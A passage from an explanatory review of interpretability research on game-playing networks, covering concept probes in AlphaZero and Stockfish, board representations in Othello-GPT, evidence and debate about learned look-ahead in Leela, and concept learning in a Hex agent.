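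This doesn't show that AlphaZero neglects pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so a probe needs more weights to read a concept about them, which the sparsity penalty discourages. McGrath and colleagues also found an activation that responds to opposing pawns in the centre through all 20 layers. The network therefore carries some pawn information forward, but it may not combine it into the totals the researchers chose.

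Kramnik observed that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had networks from different stages of training play 1,000 games from a set of ten quiet openings and 1,000 from a set of ten sharp ones. From step 32,000 to step 64,000, the network gained 365 rating points in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones. From step 64,000 to step 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. They call this circumstantial evidence. It may be weaker still, since 58 per cent of the later games from quiet openings were draws, against 34 per cent from sharp ones. If quiet openings lead to more draws, the draws would shrink the measured gain in those openings even if the network had improved equally in both.

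They attribute the order of learning to search. Early in training, the policy head gives nearly equal probabilities to all moves, so the search spreads its simulations widely and cannot look far ahead. A tactic brings a gain within a few moves, but a positional advantage may not bring one until much later. The network can learn to value the positional advantage only once its policy has narrowed the search enough to reach that later gain. If this is right, the network learns positional judgement from the results of search, even if, once trained, it can make that judgement in one forward pass.

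### The network inside Stockfish

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied similar methods to Stockfish 14.1's evaluation network, which is small and has no policy head. Stockfish 14.1 could also use its old handwritten evaluation, so they could compare the two on the same positions. They trained probes on the network's input and first hidden layer, using a different penalty that shrinks weights without forcing them to zero. They did not probe deeper because the network then splits into eight branches for different numbers of pieces and compresses the information heavily.

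All the concepts became easier to read after the first layer, but by very different amounts. The score for "winnable", a term that adjusts for endgames that are hard to win, rose more than fourfold, while the score for space barely improved. Material was easy to read at every stage of the game, but king safety and threats were generally hard to read.

The researchers also measured how much each handwritten term contributes to the two evaluations.

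| Term | Share of variation, handwritten evaluation | Share of variation, network evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 57% | 41% |
| Winnable | 15% | 19% |
| King safety | 9% | 2% |
| Imbalance | 8% | 4% |
| Passed pawns | 5% | 6% |
| Mobility | 4% | 2% |

The network's figures are hard to interpret because the shares for all 13 terms add up to about 75 per cent, but Pálsson and Björnsson say elsewhere that the terms together explain less than half of the variation. However, they consistently find that the handwritten version of king safety contributes little to the network's evaluation.

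In the handwritten column, material, imbalance and the partly material "winnable" term account for about 80 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. A probe of AlphaZero might therefore reach an r² of 0.75 on the total score mainly by detecting which side has more pieces. The comparison is rough because Pálsson and Björnsson used a later version of Stockfish and different positions, but the total score is still weak evidence for positional concepts. The separate scores for terms such as king safety are more informative.

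Pálsson and Björnsson think the network has found a better way of evaluating king safety that does not match the handwritten formula, rather than lacking the concept. They looked at positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluations of such attacks were more realistic. The network also detected forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the handwritten formula needs search to find.

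When a probe uses a handwritten formula as its standard, a low score may mean that the network's version of a concept is better than the researchers' version. But good judgement of attacks does not prove that the network has one general concept of king safety. The comparison of evaluations would look the same if the network recognised many specific attacking patterns separately.

### Networks that see only the moves

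AlphaZero receives the board as input, so no probe is needed to tell whether it represents where the pieces are. Othello-GPT, a language model trained on the board game Othello, receives only a list of moves. A move in Othello traps a line of the opponent's discs and flips their colour, so it can change many squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes Othello-GPT as an eight-layer model that learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play, without being given the rules or shown a board.

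Li and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2023, trained probes that recovered the whole board from its activations. When they changed the activations to correspond to a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. Their probes were nonlinear, however, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such probes might have computed the board themselves.

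Nanda and colleagues largely answered this objection later in 2023. They found that linear probes worked if each disc was labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that these probes were more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer. Labelling the discs black or white did not work, because a disc's colour depends both on whether it belongs to the player to move and on whose turn it is, and a linear probe's weighted sum cannot combine two yes-or-no facts in that way. A probe can therefore miss information that the network holds in a readable form because the researcher has described it from the wrong point of view.

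Later work has mostly confirmed that the activations encode the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes also recover the board from models trained on variants of Othello, although less accurately in early layers and in models trained on several games at once. Cao and colleagues also recovered the board from the original model.

Researchers still disagree about what the readable board shows. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as evidence that the network has an internal model of the game rather than relying on superficial statistics. Cao and colleagues describe a result by Vafa and colleagues that points the other way. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could treat the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. When Vafa's group replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal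 ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The kind of training data evidently matters, because the version trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently in this way.

Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games. The probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game but stayed at about 7 per cent or less, and linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves in its activations. They leave open whether the model uses that distinction. They also discuss earlier work that traced part of the board update to individual artificial neurons, including one that responds to a particular kind of capture and flips the trapped discs in the model's record of the board. A network can therefore compute an accurate overall representation using many narrow rules, so finding an abstract representation doesn't rule out a stock of patterns.

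Researchers have also read the board from the activations of language models trained on written chess moves, including Chess-GPT (Karvonen, 2024). These results show that a network can infer facts not stated in its input when they help it predict moves. They reveal little about positional judgement, because judging whether a king is safe takes more than knowing where the pieces stand. Othello-GPT learned from random games, so its training did not reward distinguishing good moves from bad ones.

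### What a high score leaves open

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose a network tracked only whether the queens were still on the board. A probe for king safety would have some success, because kings are generally in more danger while the queens remain. Testing the probe on new positions would not reveal the mistake, because the same correlation would hold there. This happened with the probe for total score in AlphaZero, which was evidently responding to the chance to capture a queen, something Stockfish's formula does not count in the same way.

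Comparing the probe's score with one obtained from the raw input rules out the crudest correlates. The presence of queens, for example, is already easy to read from the raw input, so it could not explain a score that rises with training and depth. The probe must be detecting something the trained network has made easier to read. That could still be something closely related to the intended concept, such as the number of pieces attacking squares near the king, which is one ingredient of Stockfish's king-safety score.

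Separating such related concepts requires changing one while holding the others fixed, which is often impossible on a chessboard. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, where moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may create a combination of activations that no real position would produce, which may make the output of later layers incoherent.

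There is also no score above which a network counts as representing a concept. McGrath and colleagues accept this and rely on comparisons, treating a sharp jump during training as stronger evidence than a high score alone. Garg's floor and ceiling make the comparisons more exact but do not provide a threshold.

An imperfect score can also have causes unrelated to how well the network represents the concept. Suppose a set of activations, one for each square, records exactly where the enemy queen can be captured. A probe needs a weight for every square to use all of them, but the sparsity penalty may leave weights only on the squares where queens are most often captured. r² would then be below 1 even though the activations contain all the information. For a composite concept such as threats, the network may also identify the same threats as Stockfish but rate their seriousness differently.

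Most of the tests also start from concepts people already have, so they cannot detect concepts people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* tries to overcome this limitation.

The hardest question is whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Imbalance is easy to read from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, which is the only layer that feeds the two heads directly. It can therefore affect the output only through what later layers have computed from it, or in a form that the probe misses. Fitting the value head's output to human concepts shows that AlphaZero tends to give higher values to positions in which Stockfish's formula rates its king as safer. But this method calculates the concepts from the board and never uses the activations, so it can't show whether the network relies on the direction that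 a king-safety probe found or on a different computation whose results usually agree with it.

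## Look-ahead inside a single forward pass

If a network calculates within its forward pass, its rating without search reflects both calculation and judgement. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), found signs of such calculation in Leela in a narrow class of tactical positions. Researchers disagree about whether the network is looking ahead or has only learned patterns that span several moves.

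### Look-ahead, search and multi-move patterns

In one puzzle from the paper, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black has to capture the knight with the pawn on h7. The capture opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Without that last move, White would have lost a knight for nothing.

A network that picks the knight move in one forward pass has looked ahead if it represented the rook's later move to h4 and used that representation to choose the knight move. Jenner gave roughly this definition in a podcast interview, *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), and said that it doesn't specify the procedure. The network might work backward from the mate on h4 to a move that prepares it, or forward from each possible first move to what could follow.

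Full search also compares several lines of play. Jenner's forum post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which shares the paper's title, gives the example of a hypothetical network that follows a single promising line, finds that it fails, and falls back on a safe-looking move without examining where that leads. This would be look-ahead, but arguably not search.

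A multi-move pattern is a stored arrangement of pieces that the network links directly to a first move. A commenter on the post, p.b., describes how the knight sacrifice could work this way. The network would learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. These conditions imply the later moves, since the rook needs a square from which to give mate, but the network would never work through those moves.

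### How activation patching works

The Leela network in the study is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other. The policy head scores each move using only the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. This design led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores later moves on the squares they involve.

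To test the guess, they used activation patching, which shows where in a network the information behind a decision lies:

1. Run the original position through the network and record the probability of the right move.
2. Make a slightly altered position in which that move no longer works, run it through the network and save all the activations.
3. Run the original position again, but at one layer replace the activations on one square with those saved from the altered position.
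4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the new probability of the right move.
5. Repeat this for other squares and layers.

If the probability drops sharply, the replaced activations carried information that the network needed and that differs between the two positions. Unlike a probe, this method changes the network's computation, so it can show that the output depends on that information.

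In the knight puzzle, the altered position differs from the original only on h6. This square lies between h4 and the king on h8 and has to be empty for the mate to work, so the alteration must have put something there. In an early layer, patching h6 necessarily has the largest effect, since the inputs are the same everywhere else. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although nothing stands on it yet. In the late layers, the effect is largest on g6, where the policy head reads the score of the knight move. Information about the blocked file apparently reaches the rook's future square before the square of the knight's move.

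If the altered position differs from the original in many ways, patching almost any square will change the output, and the test won't locate anything specific. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants of each position, each with a pawn added or removed or a piece moved. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the right move to below 10 per cent but hardly affected a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. An added enemy pawn that guards g6, for example, would make both networks less likely to choose the knight move, so that variant would be discarded. The remaining variants spoil the move for a reason that only the stronger network detects, possibly by looking ahead.

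They also had to adapt Leela, which normally receives previous positions as well as the current one. Inventing a believable history for every altered position would have been difficult, so they trained the network a little more until it played equally well from the current position alone. Like the 2026 network, this version of Leela had learned from an earlier Leela network's searches, not from its own games.

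### The puzzles and the follow-up square

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network assigned any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent, or if Leela assigned any of them a probability below 50 per cent. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise there would be no single later move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

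The filter favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects below are generally much stronger in these puzzles, so the averages describe sacrifices better than tactics as a whole. The filter also leaves out puzzles that Leela fails. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that Leela solves some of these in a middle layer but loses the solution by the output.

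The researchers count half-moves. The player's first move is number one, the opponent's reply is number two and the player's follow-up is number three. They measured each effect in log odds,

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right move. A probability of 50 per cent has log odds of zero, and equal drops in log odds divide the odds by equal factors.

Patching the square where the follow-up lands (h4 in the example) had a large effect in the middle layers. At layer 10 it reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which they expected to matter. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37. The comparison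 is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against the strongest of about 61 others.

The square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look worse.

### How the information reaches the first move

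If the network uses the follow-up to choose the first move, it must carry information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the follow-up's square to the first move's.

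They then set only that weight to zero. In just over 10 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. Such a large effect from a single weight is remarkable, since the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass. But when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, removing the other 4,095 weights did more harm than removing this one.

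Other heads follow the way a piece moves. Of the 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after it reaches its later square. To test this, they took puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up move. They blocked information leaving the square where that move ends, but only in the heads for the piece that made it. For a rook going from d4 to h4, they would block information leaving h4 in the rook heads, except towards d4, so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

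Their probe for the follow-up imitates the way an attention head matches squares. If h(y) stands for the activations on square y, and a is the square where the first move lands, the probe gives each square y the score

score(y) = U h(y) · V h(a)

plus a constant, where U and V are two matrices learned in training. It predicts that the follow-up will land on the square with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a Leela network with random parameters was right 15 per cent of the time.

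The control shows that the probe does not work out the follow-up by itself from a scrambled copy of the board. It can't show whether the network represents h4 as the square where a rook will land or only as a square that matters to the sacrifice. Jenner told Filan that he would hesitate to make any claim about the network's mechanism from the probe alone. Removing the probe's direction from the activations often damaged play, but so did random changes. Jenner also had no result in which adding a direction changed the network's move.

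The interventions support a claim about what the network uses. Jenner and colleagues found broadly the same effects when they repeated the interventions and measured the value head's predicted chance of winning instead of the policy head's output.

Even within the filtered set, some puzzles showed no effect. In his post, Jenner adds that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in normal positions throughout a game. He guesses that some look-ahead happens in every forward pass but often makes no difference because simpler rules already settle the move. Nobody has tested this guess. The study is therefore evidence about sharp tactics, and it leaves open how the network chooses a move when no forcing move is available.

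### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same Leela network to the fifth and seventh half-moves, the player's third and fourth moves. Cruz used the original puzzles for the fifth half-move and a new set of about 2,200 for the seventh. Long puzzles are scarce, so he had to relax the filter for the new set.

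Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land, using a new digit for each new square. The knight sacrifice is 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. The effect of patching the square of the fifth half-move varied widely with the label. It was strong in puzzles labelled 11223, where the opponent's first two replies land on the squares the player has just moved to and the player then moves to a third square. The effect was moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233.

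At the seventh half-move, patching had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that this is close to the network's limit. The network seems to represent at most the player's next three moves after the present one, the last only weakly. In other games, researchers have searched for look-ahead over dozens of steps.

L12H12 is also involved at these distances. It responds most strongly when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move lands on a different one. This holds for half-moves one to three, three to five and five to seven. L12H12 also responds more strongly when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in lines that don't. In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head stands out.

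Both sides can cite this result. The head looks like a reusable part, because a network that had stored each combination separately would have no obvious reason to use one head for the same relation at different points in a line. But the head is specialised for a particular sequence of landing squares, as one would expect of a pattern detector. The rule also has exceptions. In puzzles labelled 12334, the head mainly carries information from the third half-move, whereas Cruz's hypothesis predicts the fifth. Cruz writes of "general pattern-matching mechanisms" and accepts that his methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

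It is unclear how the network uses the opponent's moves. A probe can read them from the activations with high accuracy, but patching the activations on their squares has no significant direct effect on the network's choice of move unless one of the player's own moves lands on the same square. The opponent's moves may affect the choice indirectly, in a way that patching a single square misses. Or the network may represent them without relying on them much, which would be odd for look-ahead, because whether a combination works depends on how the opponent can reply.

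### Competing lines

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles with one clearly best line, so they make no claim about search. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and every later move in both lines at least 70 per cent. He also excluded mates and required distinct landing squares. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met the conditions.

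In these puzzles, patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternative moves. It suggests that the network represents follow-ups to two different first moves in the same forward pass, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The policy head's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others, even if the network scored each move separately. L12H12 also passed information within each line but not noticeably between them.

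A small test that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to showing that the network compares lines. He and his colleagues set up a few positions in which two different first moves each lead to mate. The network's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects combined. The value head thus behaved as if either mate were enough to win, as it would if the network took the better of two lines. They did not publish the test, and they never made it systematic because such positions are hard to find automatically.

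Lin and colleagues studied a newer Leela network with a different method, approximating its layers with a large set of features. Many of these correspond to something a chess player can name, such as the squares a bishop can reach. They then removed features one at a time and recorded which moves lost probability and which later features changed. The chains of features leading to different candidate moves ran largely in parallel. This fits the design of the policy head, which scores each move from its start and destination squares, but one would not expect it if the network worked through one line and then used the result to decide where to look next, as tree search does.

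Lin and colleagues also analyze a position in which the network missed a mate on h7. The network had passed on the information that White's bishop on d3 supports the queen's capture on h7, and had also accounted for the defending rook on f7. They attribute the miss to the network giving too much weight to what White's pawn on g2 has to defend. A procedure that examined the position after the capture would find checkmate, which makes the pawn's defensive duties irrelevant. In this position, at least, the network seems to have combined evidence for and against the move without computing the position it leads to.

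### The case for multi-move patterns

p.b. does not dispute the measurements. The objection in the comments on Jenner's post is that these methods could not distinguish look-ahead from multi-move patterns even in principle, because both need the same information.

Early in training, the network might sacrifice the knight on g6 whenever the pieces were in roughly the right places, and sometimes be wrong. It would then learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the file, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. To recognize these exceptions, the network would need to represent whether the rook can use h4. Patching h4 would destroy that information, which would reduce the probability of the knight move, as Jenner and colleagues observed.

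The same argument covers much of their other evidence. L12H12 would carry the answer from h4 to g6, where the pattern uses it. The rook heads would detect whether a rook on h4 attacks the king, which is one of the pattern's conditions. A probe could read h4 from the activations because the pattern has to mark the square in some way. In p.b.'s view, the two explanations differ in how the information got there. Look-ahead is a general procedure that follows the moves the network predicts and assesses the resulting positions. Patterns come from growing specialisation, so the network could not find the combination if the pattern were missing from the training data.

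Jenner replied that the difference is one of degree. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, or a version that also works mirrored on the other side of the board. It could learn something broader, such as that the pawn on h7 cannot safely capture on g6 because it shields the king, which would also apply to captures by pieces other than a knight. Learning ever broader rules would eventually lead to a general algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle. He agrees that it probably does not run a fully general algorithm, but argues that the attention heads work across a wide range of positions, not just one pattern.

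p.b. accepts that the network has general components, such as circuits that compute whether a bishop can reach a given square. The doubt is whether it can combine them in new ways. Suppose the training games never included a bishop dropping back to block this kind of mate. A network that looks ahead would follow the line, reach the position after the rook's move and find the block. A pattern-based network might compute that the bishop can reach h6 without connecting this to the sacrifice.

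Jenner answered that generalisation of this kind also comes in degrees. A network that has learned the block against a rook on h4 might recognise it only there, anywhere on the h-file, against every rook mate, or even when the rook traps a queen instead of a king. He sees no clear point on this scale where pattern recognition stops and look-ahead begins. p.b. replied that the argument only needs some part of the scale to be plainly pattern recognition and still produce the published results, even if there is no sharp boundary.

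### Does the value head register the win?

p.b. then looked for a test that might separate the two explanations and compared Leela's two outputs. If the policy head picks the right first move because the network has found a forced mate, the value head should predict a win with high confidence. If the policy head picks it because the position resembles a pattern, the value head may have no idea that the game is won.

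The test used composed problems, which are positions invented as puzzles and unlike those in normal games. p.b. started with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish. This left 54,424. In many of these, White has several easy ways to win and the difficulty is winning quickly, which Leela's training did not reward. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

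Leela's policy head chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. The value head's average estimate of White's chance of winning was about 40 per cent in the problems the policy head solved and about 30 per cent in the others, regardless of the length of the mate, although every position was a forced win. The distributions of these estimates also looked similar for solved and unsolved problems, with no clear group of confident predictions.

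The value head also relied heavily on material. In solved problems where White was far behind in material, its average estimate of White's chance of winning fell to about zero. A player who had calculated the mate would know that the missing pieces did not matter. The ten-point difference between solved and unsolved problems could reflect differences between the positions, such as the material balance, rather than whether the network had found the solution.

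p.b. draws a further argument from the length of the mates. Calculation gets harder as a line gets longer, but Leela solved the longer mates more often. p.b. explains this by the habits of problem composers, who have to put their surprise into the first move when the mate is short. This explanation weakens the argument, since it means that short and long problems differ in more than length. On the forced mates that Miłosz and colleagues used, a newer Leela network did worse as the mates got longer.

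The comparison between the two heads is stronger evidence. It shows that in difficult and unusual positions, Leela can choose a winning move without evaluating the position as won. p.b. allows that the network might combine patterns with some look-ahead, but rules out deliberate calculation as the source of a substantial part of its success.

Jenner thought the problems were too hard for that conclusion. He suggested that in many of them Leela hasn't found the solution and plays the right first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural for unrelated reasons. His own study had tried to exclude such cases by dropping every puzzle in which the weak network found the right first move. A correct answer in the remaining puzzles was better evidence that Leela had found the hidden tactic. p.b. had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that this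 would select problems such networks are bad at.

The value-head results from Jenner and colleagues support part of this reply. In their puzzles, interfering with the follow-up's square lowered both the predicted chance of winning and the probability of the right move. The value head can therefore use information about a later move, and its failure on composed problems does not show a general inability to do so. But limited-range look-ahead and a stock of patterns learned from normal games would both work on short tactics and fail on complicated problems, so this mix of success and failure does not settle the dispute.

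### What still divides the two sides

p.b. proposed a thought experiment that comes nearer to the disputed point. Train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. Remove one tactical motif from the training data for mate prediction, but leave it in the data for choosing moves. The network would still know how to play the combination. If it looks ahead, it can follow its own moves to the end and report the mate. If it relies on patterns, it has never connected this one with mate and should miss it, which is what p.b. expects to happen almost every time.

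Jenner expects the network to predict the mate correctly if the missing motif is narrow, but he is much less sure if the motif is as broad as all back-rank mates. He also expects more success if both predictions come from small output stages on top of a shared network, as Leela's do. But if shared computation alone can make the network succeed, success would be less clear evidence of look-ahead than p.b. intended.

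Jenner and p.b. disagree less about Leela itself than this exchange suggests. Jenner thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, and he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he rejects the claim that p.b.'s results rule out a larger role for look-ahead. He could not name an experiment on which the two would clearly make different predictions, even after p.b. suggested retraining Leela on help-mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate.

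p.b. and Jenner still disagree about what counts as look-ahead. p.b. compares it to the effort a person makes to play out moves mentally, which can give near certainty about a combination nobody has seen before. By that standard, recognizing a pattern is not look-ahead, however broad the pattern is. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game, after checking its conditions, and would not call that looking ahead. Jenner requires only that the network represent a specific later move and that its present choice depend on that move. His experiments are good evidence of this for sacrifices and other sharp tactics, but little evidence of the ability p.b. has in mind, because they do not test whether the network can follow a forcing line whose pattern was missing from its training.

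## Do the encoded concepts decide the move?

Jenner's standard for look-ahead also suits positional concepts. A network uses a concept if changing its representation of the concept, and nothing else, changes its play in the way the concept predicts. Suppose one direction in the activations represents danger to the player's own king. Strengthening it should make the network choose defensive moves more often and leave the pawns in front of its king where they are. If the network merely plays worse, the intervention has damaged it and provides little evidence about king safety.

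Behavioural tests check whether a system uses a concept by giving it positions where finding the right move depends on applying that concept. They cannot show what inside the network produced the move. Steering changes the network's activations by adding a direction that represents the concept. If play changes as expected, the direction can influence the move, although the added signal may be stronger than any the network produces by itself. Feature removal takes out something the network computed for the position. If the move changes, it depended on that feature, but if the move stays the same, another part of the network may carry the same information. Steering and removal both need a comparison with random changes of similar size, because almost any large disturbance alters a network's output.

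### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move or leave the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero agent trained on a 9×9 board. They chose nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour that don't touch each other but both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Another is the dead cell, an empty cell that cannot affect the result whichever colour fills it, so playing there wastes a move.

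For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained a linear probe on every layer. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way. A shuffled board holds the same information, but its patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. A concept's score is the probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones.

Each concept had 100 behavioural tests alongside its probes. In a test for the bridge, Black has a complete chain across the board except for one bridge, and White attacks it. Black wins by filling the bridge's remaining cell and otherwise loses. In a test for dead cells, the agent plays the game out against itself, and the test checks whether it ever fills the dead cell.

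By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse on the concepts that mark cells to avoid, making pointless moves in about a quarter of those tests. The probes also detected these concepts less well. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a pointless move when it doesn't change the result. A system that learns from results alone can therefore represent a concept only weakly, even when the concept is correct and useful to people.

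They then compared 21 versions of the agent saved during training. The agent began to pass the tests with search before its policy head could pass them alone, and test results began to improve before probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers the concepts and the network learns them later. That order fits the training loop, but the result shows only that search finds the right moves first. Each test has a forced win, so a search can find the winning reply by playing out the moves, without representing a bridge at all.

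The right moves had begun to score higher than most others before the policy head could pass the tests. The network might have been learning the layout of the board at that stage, since its design does not specify which cells are neighbours. To check this, Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's weights for each pair of cells. The weights for neighbouring cells became more alike only after the first improvement in the tests. They found no fixed order in which the network learned simple concepts before complex ones.

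Lovering and colleagues also distinguish short-term from long-term versions of the same concept. A bridge is short-term if completing it wins the game, because the player's pieces already reach both edges. It is long-term if it lies in the open and helps the player without yet winning. Probes detect short-term concepts best in the last layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. Short-term concepts may need more layers because they depend on the whole board, or they may be represented near the output because they bear directly on the next move. Lovering and colleagues tested neither explanation.

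A bridge in the open is close to a positional concept, since it lasts and brings no immediate gain. However, the behavioural tests all connect the pattern to the edges, so they test the short-term version. The study shows that the network encodes the long-term version, but not that the network uses it. An agent could pass even the short-term tests by following a broader rule, such as blocking a chain the opponent is about to finish. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they never changed a representation to see whether play would change.

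*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts become harder to decode in the deeper layers of a chess transformer, as several did in AlphaZero. Probes alone cannot show whether those layers still use these concepts.

### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Another approach is to ask which move the network would play if it stopped at a given layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek did this for the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. Their method, an adaptation of one called the logit lens, works as follows:

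1. Run the position through the network as usual up to the chosen layer.
2. Set everything that the later layers would add to zero, but keep the steps that rescale the activations.
3. Feed the result to the policy head and read off the move probabilities.

The method trains nothing new, so it cannot learn to compute the answer itself, as a powerful probe can. Sandmann and colleagues measured the strength of each layer, from 0 to 14, by having the resulting policies play a tournament.

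| Policy read after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Strength barely changes between layers 5 and 10 and then rises steeply. The last layer adds about 600 points, so the full network should score about 97 per cent against the policy read one layer earlier. The ranking of moves also changes between layers. In one puzzle with a mate in two moves, the policy favours queen moves at the input, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. It favours the right move, a knight sacrifice, only at the output.

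In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not at the output. In one of them, Black wins by sacrificing the queen for a piece on b1. At layer 13, this move has a probability of 57 per cent, and a pawn move to b5 has 9 per cent. At the output, the pawn move leads by 36.1 per cent to 36.0, so policy play would miss the win.

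They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. In 68.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's choice is a quiet move. About 46 per cent of the solutions end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

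A middle layer might favour the right move by luck. In the queen sacrifice, the winning capture already has a 63 per cent probability after layer 0, probably because early layers favour captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the player's next move had an unusually large effect in about 86 per cent of the puzzles they could test. A probe predicted the follow-up from the activations with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

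They also blocked the attention weight in head L12H12 that carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. They tried this on 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. The right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8 per cent when they blocked the head's other 4,095 weights together. When they blocked both the original weight and the matching weight in a second head, the right move lost first place in 44.4 per cent. Look-ahead therefore still operates in most forgotten puzzles, and in many of them the middle-layer solution depends on it. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes.

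At the start of a forgotten puzzle, the value head gives the player only a 21.6 per cent chance of winning on average, even though the position is winning. After the right move, its estimate rises to 75.6 per cent. In 97 per cent of cases, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the policy head's choice, so choosing moves by the value head's estimates would avoid most of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low first estimate as an average of the winning chances after each possible move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities. That average is 23.0 per cent, close to the value head's 21.6 per cent.

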